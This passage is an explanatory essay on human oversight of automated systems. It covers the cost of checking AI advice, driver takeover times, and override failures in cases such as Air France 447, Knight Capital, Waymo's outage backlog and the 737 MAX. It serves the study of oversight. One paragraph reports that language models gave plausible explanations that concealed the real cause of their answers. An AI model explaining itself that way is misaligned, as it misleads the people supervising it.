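An explanation is most useful when it lets people check an answer with less effort than working it out themselves. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed this with mazes, in five experiments with 731 participants. A simulated AI system suggested which exit a maze led to, and in some conditions it highlighted the path. The explanations reduced participants' reliance on wrong suggestions on difficult mazes, where following a highlighted path is much quicker than solving the maze. They did not do so on easy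 mazes, which participants could solve almost as quickly as they could check the path.

The trade-off can be written as a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that the advice is wrong, L the loss from accepting wrong advice, r the cost of doing the task oneself, and v the cost of checking the advice. Suppose that checks always reveal errors, and that anyone who finds an error then does the task by hand. The average costs are:

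| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Accept without checking | pL |
| Do the task oneself | r |
| Check, and redo the task if the advice is wrong | v + pr |

Checking is the cheapest of the three when

v < (1 − p)r and v < p(L − r)

Suppose a task takes 10 minutes, following wrong advice wastes 200 minutes, and one recommendation in ten is wrong. Accepting every recommendation wastes 20 minutes per task on average, while doing the task oneself takes 10. If an explanation lets people check a recommendation in 2 minutes, checking each one and doing the task themselves when it is wrong takes 3 minutes on average. If the explanation is so unclear that the check takes 9.5 minutes, the average rises to 10.5 and people would do better to ignore the advice.

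Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system improves until only one recommendation in 100 is wrong. Accepting without checking now loses people 2 minutes on average, and using the 2-minute check loses them 2.1, so they have a good reason to stop checking. For a very reliable system, only an almost effortless check is worth making every time, unless the loss from an error is very large.

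This may explain why transparency did better in some of the studies of proposals that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. Participants in those studies could compare a plan's speed, fuel use or coverage with requirements they already knew. By contrast, when an AI system highlights the words that led it to call a review positive, the reader still has to read the review. A coloured patch on a mammogram shows a radiologist where the system found something suspicious, but the radiologist still has to judge the tissue and search the rest of the image for anything the system missed.

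General information about a system sometimes reduces the work of checking more than explanations of individual answers would. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know the system's strengths and weaknesses so that they could concentrate on the answers it was likely to get wrong. However, a list of known weaknesses does not help with failures that nobody has seen before.

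### What transparency costs

Each item added to a display leaves less attention for the others. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that too many signals can mask each other, and Skraaning and colleagues expect that showing operators everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload them. Experiments have found less overload than this suggests. Only two of the papers in the 2022 review found signs of higher workload. In one, the sign was longer eye fixations, and in the other, the increase apparently came from the extra reading. But most of the tasks were simpler than running a plant, and participants did not also have to handle a flood of alarms.

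Reading an explanation also takes time. At four words a second, 60 words take 15 seconds, and the operator in the earlier override example had only ten. But good information can save time by sparing the operator a search. Among studies of proposals, transparency sped up responses in two, slowed them in one and made no difference in another. When a failure leaves only seconds to act, a display should immediately show the system's state and the required action, and leave the reasons for later.

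Another risk is that an explanation sounds right but misdescribes what the machine did. Skraaning and colleagues expect that operators of future nuclear plants may have to rely on simplified accounts of AI systems that nobody fully understands. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a simplified account matches the real system in 95 per cent of cases, and that the system fails in 1 per cent. All the failures could be among the 5 per cent of cases where the account is wrong. Engineers usually build such accounts to fit typical cases, and failures are often untypical.

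AI systems that explain themselves in words have the same problem. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two language models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, and their average accuracy fell. Their explanations gave plausible reasons for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern. A supervisor who believed such an explanation would look for the fault in the model's reasoning about the question, even though the cause was the order of the answers in the samples. Maintainers and investigators therefore also need an independent record of what went into the system and what it did.

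## Taking over in time

A person who has noticed and understood a failure still has to act before it does harm. Suppose a driver is reading a phone while the car drives itself at 120 km/h, or about 33 metres a second. A tone sounds because a stationary vehicle is blocking the lane. The times in the table are invented.

| What the driver does | Time (seconds) | Distance covered (metres) |
|---|---|---|
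| Notices the tone | 0.5 | 17 |
| Looks up at the road | 0.7 | 23 |
| Understands that the lane is blocked | 1.5 | 50 |
| Chooses between braking and changing lane | 1.0 | 33 |
| Moves a foot to the brake and presses it | 0.5 | 17 |
| Total | 4.2 | 140 |

Even with hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs another 69 metres to stop, so its sensors must detect the obstacle about 210 metres ahead.

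People often overlap these steps. This driver might grasp the wheel after 1.5 seconds, while still working out what is on the road. A sensor in the wheel would then detect the driver's hand about two seconds before the driver decided what to do.

The driver's first action may also be poor. Roche and colleagues (2020) found that drivers who intervened while an automated car was braking in an emergency tended to brake too hard or change lanes unnecessarily. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of this research, lists fatigue and alcohol as influences on how well people control the car after taking over, but not on how quickly they take over. A tired driver may therefore take over promptly but still drive badly.

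### How long drivers take

Takeover time runs from the request or need to take control until the person acts on the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, and the mean of these was 2.72 seconds. A car at 120 km/h covers about 90 metres in that time.

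The individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, or 23 to 660 metres at the same speed. Much of this variation came from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment with an average of 0.87 seconds, participants only had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign. In the experiment with the slowest average, participants had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

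Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 |
| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 |
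| Receiving a sound or vibration instead of only a visual request | −1.41 |

The last result rests on five or fewer studies. The effect of having more time makes a slow average hard to interpret, since drivers may be unable to respond faster or may see no need to. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers separate ability from motivation. The improvement on the second attempt suggests that experiments with repeated takeovers underestimate how long a driver would need after months without one.

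Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, reviewed 25 earlier studies and found average takeover times from 1.14 to 15 seconds. In their own experiment, 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph took back control when there was no emergency. This took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, the car would travel about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest. Drivers who were busy with another task took longer, and their times varied more.

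Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to plan for the whole range of drivers, not only the average. Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the meta-analysis, likewise point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that averages hide much slower individuals and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

The average takeover time can be misleading because some drivers respond much more slowly. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. Half the drivers will take over within 2.7 seconds, but one in 100 will need more than 8 seconds and one in 1,000 more than 11.5. If a million drivers each receive one request and have 8 seconds to respond, about 10,000 will be too late.

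Earlier reviews, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, judged that less than 7 seconds' notice was too little for a fully distracted driver to take over and that 10 seconds seemed adequate. A car at 120 km/h travels 333 metres in 10 seconds. It can give that much notice before the end of a motorway, which is marked on its map, but often cannot when an object falls off a lorry.

### Waiting for the car to act

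In most takeover experiments, the driver receives a request to take control. But many cars on sale steer and control their speed while requiring the driver to watch the road, and they may miss an obstacle without warning. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this situation with 106 Volvo employees on a track in Sweden. The test car followed another car at up to 70 km/h.

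In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise the car. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the test car braked by itself for an obstacle.

The researchers gave the other 76 drivers fuller instructions. Sixteen read a short manual about the car's limits and the driver's responsibility, and 60 had training that covered the car's failure to detect objects on the road. All 76 received reminders if they looked away too much. After half an hour, the car in front swerved and revealed either an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish about 60 metres ahead, leaving three seconds before impact. The test car neither braked nor warned the driver. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the obstacle, although nearly all were watching the road in the final seconds.

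In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video recordings to note when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel and steered. The obstacle was briefly visible about 11 seconds ahead, before the car in front hid it again. Drivers typically showed surprise more than 7 seconds before reaching the obstacle, at about the same time whether they later said they had or had not trusted the car to handle it.

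The median low-trust driver steered 1.91 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and the median high-trust driver steered 1.10 seconds before reaching it. At 70 km/h, those times are equivalent to 37 and 21 metres. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. Of those 21, about 95 per cent said they had expected the car to act, and one said, "At first I thought, no it might handle this".

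Holding the wheel did not seem to help. In the experiment with classroom training, 9 of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who did not have to. These groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the drivers who had to hold the wheel did not steer any earlier. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that hands on the wheel could still help with other failures, such as the wheel suddenly turning the wrong way.

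A driver who wrongly expects the car to avoid an obstacle can discover the mistake only by waiting until the car should have acted. Suppose a car normally starts to avoid obstacles 2 seconds before impact. If the driver waits another half a second to be sure and then needs a second to steer, only half a second remains, or about 10 metres at 70 km/h. Drivers have more reason to wait if the car usually copes well, and less time left after waiting if it normally intervenes late.

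The 28 per cent crash rate does not predict how often drivers would crash on real roads, because participants knew they were in a test, with staff sitting behind them, and some thought that hitting the target would be harmless. They also rated their trust afterwards, so the crash may have influenced their answers. The test still shows that people can watch an obstacle approach and wait for the car to respond, whatever the exact percentage.

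Researchers later repeated the same kind of event with an automated car that asked the driver to take over beforehand, and fewer drivers crashed. A request makes clear who should act, but the car can issue one only if it detects the problem. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a more recent simulator study, tested cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Drivers began to respond to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, than when they drove by hand.

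Victor and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should either build cars that do not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. The second option is difficult, since explicit training did not achieve this for about a quarter of the drivers who received it.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with one supervisor at the wheel. The supervisor had been looking down at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h.

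The software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The alert to the supervisor sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 4 metres from Herzberg.

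Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The Safety Board named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its supervisors as contributing factors. Uber relied on the supervisor to catch what the software missed, but left her to detect the hazard herself.

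### Air France Flight 447

Pilots at cruising altitude have more time to take over than drivers do, but they can lose that time if they misunderstand the failure. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings no longer agreed.

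The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, recounts that the autopilot then disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law. In this mode, the aircraft no longer automatically prevented a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

Within about two seconds, one copilot announced that he had the controls, but he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet and lost speed. This would still count as an excellent takeover by the measure used in the driving experiments.

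The procedure for unreliable airspeed told pilots to set a known nose angle and engine power, which keep the aircraft flying safely without a speed reading. BEA found that the crew never connected the missing airspeed with this procedure and were late to recognise that the aircraft had left its flight path. They also had not been trained to handle this failure by hand at high altitude.

The instruments made a correct diagnosis harder. The airspeed displays disagreed for up to about a minute. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows which way to steer, disappeared and came back several times. It sometimes indicated that the pilot should raise the nose when he needed to lower it.

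According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it. The warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the data as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right action, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. This may have suggested to the crew that lowering the nose was wrong.

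The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

The original failure required very little action. If the crew had kept roughly the same nose angle and engine power, the aircraft would have kept flying while the probes cleared. The copilot acted within seconds, but with a false or incomplete understanding of the situation, and created a more dangerous problem that the crew had less time to diagnose. Bainbridge's advice that operators practise a response that gives them time for diagnosis applies well here, but the crew must recognise when to use it.

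### Failures too fast for people

In late July 2012, the US share-trading firm Knight Capital began installing new code in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight first traded with the new code on 1 August. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, reported in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* that the program was processing 212 small customer orders when it began to send out millions of orders. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over 460 million dollars.

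A technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused an old setting, and on that server the setting switched on a function that Knight had abandoned years earlier. The function was supposed to stop after filling a customer's order. But Knight had since moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested the function, so it kept sending orders.

Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but could not find the cause. Before the market opened, the system had sent 97 internal emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Knight had no adequate procedure for such an incident, so employees tried to diagnose the program while it was trading.

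They reasonably suspected the new code, since it was the latest change, and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old function then started on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. As on Flight 447, people made the problem worse by acting on a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

Knight made about 1,500 trades and lost about 170,000 dollars every second that morning, on average. At that rate, it would have lost about 5 million dollars even if an operator had found the fault and stopped the program within 30 seconds. An automatic limit could have blocked the orders much sooner. Knight had set a limit of 2 million dollars on the account that received the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight built up unwanted positions worth about 6.65 billion dollars in 45 minutes, an average of 2.5 million a second,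 and at that rate would have reached the limit in under a second.

Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the charges. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's summary of the case, lists among the recommended safeguards a control that halts a system "in response to its own aberrant behavior". Such a control only has to detect that the number of orders or the size of a position has passed a limit, and people can investigate the cause after it has stopped the trading.

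Exchanges use a similar method for the whole market. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, US exchanges generally stop trading for 15 minutes, as they did four times in March 2020. They also pause trading in a single stock if its price moves too far too quickly. A halt based on prices would not stop a program that loses money steadily at ordinary prices, so a trading firm also needs its own limits.

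People still have to set these limits in advance and decide when to restart. A limit set too low will stop legitimate business on busy days and tempt staff to raise it. Automatic halts also require a system that is safe when it stops. A trading program can stop sending orders, but an aircraft has to keep flying.

### One person supervising many machines

A person who supervises many machines may have time to respond to any one of them but not to all of them at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

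Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car asks remote staff for confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the company received so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

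The number of staff needed to keep up is

S = N × t / T

where N is the number of cars, t is the time to answer a request, and T is the average time between requests from the same car. Suppose that a company has 1,000 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds. (These are not Waymo's figures.)

| Each car asks once every | Requests per hour | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 200 | 1.7, so at least 2 |
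| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 50 |

Suppose the company normally has five people on duty, three more than the minimum. Together they can answer 10 requests a minute. When each car starts sending a request every ten minutes, about 100 requests arrive in the first minute, and 90 of them have to wait.

The queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose each car drives for 10 minutes between requests. Five people working at full speed, still answering each request in 30 seconds, can serve all 1,000 cars once every 100 minutes. Each car then drives for 10 minutes and waits for about 90, so about 900 cars are standing still at any moment.

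This would be hard to predict from the company's ordinary records. If cars send requests independently, an average of 200 an hour means about 33 in ten minutes, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 50. A power cut produces hundreds because it gives many cars the same problem at the same time. Having enough staff for the average, or even for the busiest normal day, is therefore little evidence that people can supervise the fleet in an emergency.

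A company could keep many more staff on call, but it would have to pay people who are rarely needed, and they might not arrive in time. It could also design the cars to wait somewhere safe, such as the side of the road, so that a slow response causes only delay. A car already in a junction may not be able to do that.

Waymo has chosen to reduce the number of confirmation checks. It introduced them as a precaution when its service was smaller, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. It is now giving the cars information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", and says it will improve its emergency procedures.

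This change moves some decisions from people back to the cars. It makes sense if the staff nearly always confirmed the car's plan, because the check then caused delay and prevented few mistakes. If they often corrected the car, removing the check could make the junctions more dangerous. Waymo did not publish how often its staff disagreed with the cars, how many requests they received or how long the cars waited. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often handle a dark signal, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the checks were necessary.

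## Whether the machine yields

An override that comes in time still fails if the machine does not respond to it. For a command to take effect, five things have to be true:

- A control for the purpose exists. Drivers who face phantom braking may have no quick one.
- The person knows about the control and can reach it.
- The control does not depend on the part that has failed. A stop button on a touch screen is useless once the screen has frozen, and a network failure can lock out the engineers who need the network to repair it.
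- The command outranks the automation's own commands.
- The command stays in force until a person cancels it.

People also need to know what kind of command they are giving. The example in the table is an infusion pump that adjusts a drug's dose based on the patient's blood pressure.

| Command | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The pump delivers nothing until a nurse restarts it | The patient may depend on the drug |
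| Pause | The pump waits, then resumes by itself | It may resume before anyone has found the fault |
| Correct | The nurse changes the rate, and the pump carries on adjusting it | The pump may change the rate back |
| Take over | The nurse sets the rate by hand from then on | The nurse has to watch the blood pressure continuously |

In an example from Mavridou and colleagues, a person has to authorise a robot's restart after a failure, so the command is a stop rather than a pause.

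### When "off" is safe

The stop button on a metal press disengages the clutch and applies a brake, so the ram stops. The press can then stand idle for a week without hurting anyone. Engineers call this a safe state, a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm.

An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. A pilot who switches off the autopilot must counter whatever forces it was countering, as the crew of a China Airlines 747 found in 1985. A power grid cannot simply stop either, because generation has to match demand from moment to moment. If operators disconnect a large power station, other stations must make up the difference within seconds, or some customers lose power. In a nuclear reactor, control rods stop the chain reaction almost at once, but radioactive decay still produces heat at about 6 per cent of full power just afterwards, so cooling must continue.

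In such systems, an "off" switch removes only one influence on a process that continues. The designer therefore has to consider what condition the process will be in when a person switches the automation off.

### A function that pilots did not know about

That condition was critical on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft has a horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail that tilts to raise or lower the nose. Pilots trim (adjust) the stabiliser so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. They can do this with thumb switches that run an electric motor, or with a hand wheel that moves the stabiliser through cables. Two cut-out switches disconnect the motor.

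MCAS was one of several automatic systems that use the same trim motor. Boeing added it to make the MAX handle like the previous 737, according to *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* by Barshi, Degani and colleagues. If another automatic system runs the trim the wrong way, the pilot can move the column in the opposite direction, which triggers a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the motor. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back would therefore stop a faulty autopilot from lowering the nose but would not stop MCAS, and pilots could not tell which system was lowering it.

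MCAS took its data from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes that measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that few people outside Boeing knew about MCAS before the Lion Air crash of October 2018. Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manuals.

The official account of that crash, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), examines the assumptions in Boeing's safety analysis about how quickly crews would respond and whether they would trim out the forces. Boeing had assumed that crews would respond within about four seconds. In 2020, a US House committee reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

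The night before the crash, another Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. Creedy (2019) reports in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that they used the cut-out switches and landed safely. But the aircraft's log contained no record of the continuous stall warning or the checklist they had used. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces the investigators' finding that the omission made the problem harder for both the mechanics and the next crew.

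Barshi and colleagues recount that the next captain countered MCAS with his thumb switches through 21 activations. He apparently never told the first officer what he was doing. When he handed over control, the first officer did not trim enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board. Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators found nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to such a malfunction.

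The thumb switches overrode MCAS only while the pilot was pressing them. They did not disable it, and it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them, so trimming briefly was not enough. A full activation lowered the trim by about 2.5 units on the cockpit scale. With the flaps up, the switches raised it by about 0.2 units a second, so undoing one activation took more than 12 seconds. If a pilot started at 4.6 units and trimmed up for only two seconds after each activation, the setting would fall to 2.1, rise to 2.5 and then fall to zero, close to the end of its range.

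### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive the next day, according to the Aviation Safety Network. Regulators required airlines to give pilots written instructions but did not require formal training. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

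The flight recorders and the official summary, reproduced in BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, give the following sequence in local time.

| Time | What happened | Step of the override |
|---|---|---|
| 8:38:44 | The left angle-of-attack reading begins to diverge and soon reaches about 75°, while the right stays near 15°. A false stall warning shakes the captain's column | Noticing: the crew knows that something is wrong |
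| 8:38:56 | The captain starts trying to engage the autopilot. It engages at the third attempt and disconnects about half a minute later | Understanding fails: the crew does not identify the false readings |
| 8:40:00 | With the flaps up, MCAS lowers the trim from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The captain pulls with about 90 pounds of force, then trims up for two seconds | The machine does not yield to the column, and the trim correction is too short |
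| 8:40:22 | MCAS starts again. The captain trims up for nine seconds and interrupts it | The machine yields, but most of the first activation's effect remains |
| 8:40:38 | At the first officer's suggestion, the crew uses the cut-out switches | Understanding and action succeed, at least in part |
| 8:40:43 | MCAS sends another command, and the stabiliser does not move | The machine yields |
| 8:41:21 | The speed passes the limit of 340 knots, with the engines still near take-off power | Carrying on becomes harder |
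| 8:41:54 | The first officer has tried to trim by hand and says that it is not working | Carrying on fails |
| About 8:43:11 | The electric trim is on again, and the crew makes two short inputs | The crew has given up its stop |
| 8:43:21 | MCAS lowers the trim from 2.3 to 1.0 unit, and the aircraft dives | The machine no longer yields |
| 8:43:44 | The recordings end | |

The crew operated the cut-out switches 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, but this left the stabiliser at 2.3 units, about half its setting before MCAS started. The switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. On earlier 737s, one of the two switches disconnected only the automatic systems, but on the MAX either switch disconnected the pilots' electric trim as well.

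MCAS could also trim the nose further down than the pilots could with their own switches. The table of trim limits in the Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020) lists an electric nose-down limit of 3.85 units with the flaps up, and MCAS went far beyond it.

For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled on their columns with an average force of 94 pounds. FlightGlobal, citing the interim investigation, reports that they needed about 40 turns of the hand wheel to restore the trim. In simulator tests at that trim setting, pilots could not turn the wheel at speeds above 220 knots. The aircraft was flying at 340 knots when the first officer tried. Aerodynamic force grows with the square of speed, so other things being equal, the force at 340 knots was (340/220)², or about 2.4, times the force at 220 knots.

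Pulling on the column made the wheel harder to turn. The pull moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, and air pressure on them loaded the screw that tilts the stabiliser. According to The Air Current's *vestigal design issue clouds 737 max crash investigations*, pilots of the much older 737-200 learned about this in training. They could relax the pull briefly and wind the wheel while the load was lower, but the aircraft would lose height each time.

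Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. The final Ethiopian report named the repeated MCAS inputs as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. BEA accepts the findings about MCAS but objects that the report neglects the crew's actions. The procedures for a stall warning and for unreliable airspeed both required the pilots to disconnect the autothrottle, but they left it on. BEA also thinks they used too little electric trim and should have reduced thrust. The US NTSB adds that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators four months before the crash.

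These criticisms are fair, but they do not make the design adequate. Telling a crew about a control does not ensure that they can use it. To recover easily, the crew had to trim for long enough, then use the cut-out switches, and keep the speed down. The FAA's directive mentioned only in a note that pilots could relieve the forces with electric trim before using the switches. These pilots had to remember this while one column was shaking and the airspeed displays disagreed. BEA also criticises the airline for distributing the instructions through software that could not confirm whether pilots had understood them.

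Boeing changed MCAS before the MAX returned to service. It now operates only if both sensors agree, and acts only once in response to a false reading. Boeing says its effect is limited so that pilots can overcome it with the control column. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training for its pilots.

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one. Detecting the error is enough for MCAS, because the aircraft can fly without it. A function that has to keep working needs another way to identify the correct reading.

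### Fighting the autopilot at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand when he accidentally activated go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from a landing. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which began to raise the nose. The pilots apparently did not realise which mode they were in and pushed hard on the column to keep descending.

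In every other mode, that push would have disconnected the autopilot. Learmount explains in Flight International that European certification rules made an exception for go-arounds. A crew landing in fog might have to abandon the approach at the last moment, and the regulators did not want an accidental push to interrupt the climb. Pilots could still disconnect the autopilot, but only deliberately.

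The autopilot responded by tilting the stabiliser further nose-up while the crew's push moved the elevators the other way. For a time the two roughly cancelled out. When the pilots disconnected the autopilot, the stabiliser stayed where it was, and the elevators could not overcome it. An automatic stall-protection system then increased engine power, which raised the nose further, to 52 degrees. The aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

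As on Flight 302, disconnecting the automation did not undo its effect, and the pilots did not use the trim to restore a normal setting. In 1993, Airbus had issued a modification that would have let a strong push disconnect the autopilot in this mode too, but China Airlines had not yet installed it. The European authorities dropped their requirement in March 1996.

### Airbus, Boeing and the final say

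Airbus and Boeing differ on whether pilots can override flight limits set by the computers. On Airbus aircraft with computerised flight controls, starting with the A320, the computers normally prevent pilots from banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding the angle at which the wings would stall. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls become heavier as the aircraft nears such limits, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed them.

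The Airbus approach lets a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain pull the stick all the way back without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. Boeing's approach lets a pilot exceed a limit the designers chose, which the pilot may have a good reason to do. When the China Airlines 747 recovered from its fall, forces of about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) damaged its tail. A strict limit like Airbus's 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery, but automatic protection might also have prevented the fall.

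The division of authority between pilots and automation is more complicated in practice. Airbus pilots can disconnect the autopilot with a firm push on the stick, and the strict limits on what they can command disappear after certain failures, as they did on Air France 447. But pilots could not stop Boeing's MCAS by pulling back on the control column.

An Airbus pilot may also need to know how to remove a limit. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in nearly the same position after take-off from Bilbao. The computers used the two readings that agreed, calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and lowered the nose. The pilots stopped the descent by pulling on the stick but had to keep pulling. After consulting the airline's engineers, they switched off one of the air-data units, which removed the limit. Unlike the crew of Flight 302,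 they had enough height and time to ask for help.

### When an override does the harm

Some machines should not yield to their operators. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Within another three minutes, the operators had shut off one of these pumps and reduced the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

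The operators at Three Mile Island had learned in training never to let the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, fill completely. Its water level was rising, so they concluded that the reactor had too much water. The reactor was actually losing water, and steam forming in the cooling system was pushing water into the tank. Roughly half of the core melted. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated for President Carter, concluded in 1979 that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

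In this case, the operators had a working override within reach, and the pumps did not speed up again by themselves. A more effective override also increases the harm that operators can do if they misdiagnose the problem.

Fighter aircraft provide evidence for giving the machine more authority. A pilot can lose consciousness in a tight turn as blood drains from the brain, or fly into the ground while concentrating on a target. Since 2014, US F-16s have had an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the pilot has not reacted by the last moment, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot.

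In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. His instructor shouted at him to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up before the student had fully regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the US Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. These cases are persuasive because the recorded flight path shows where each aircraft was heading. But a count of rescues does not show how often the system acted needlessly. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, and a pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick.

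The argument for machine authority is good in this kind of emergency. The danger is easy to define, the manoeuvre lasts only a few seconds, and waiting for consent would defeat the purpose because the person may be unable to respond.

But the machine may respond to an emergency that does not exist. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false angle-of-attack data to the flight-control computers, which twice pushed the nose down at cruising altitude. The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. More than 100 people were hurt, many because they were not wearing seat belts. MCAS also had authority to act in a defined emergency, but no such emergency existed in either crash.

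Whether people should be able to cancel an automatic action depends on how often each side is wrong. Let E be the number of real emergencies and F the number of false activations. People wrongly cancel a fraction w of the correct actions and rightly cancel a fraction c of the false ones. If each mistake does the same harm, allowing people to cancel reduces the total harm when

cF > wE

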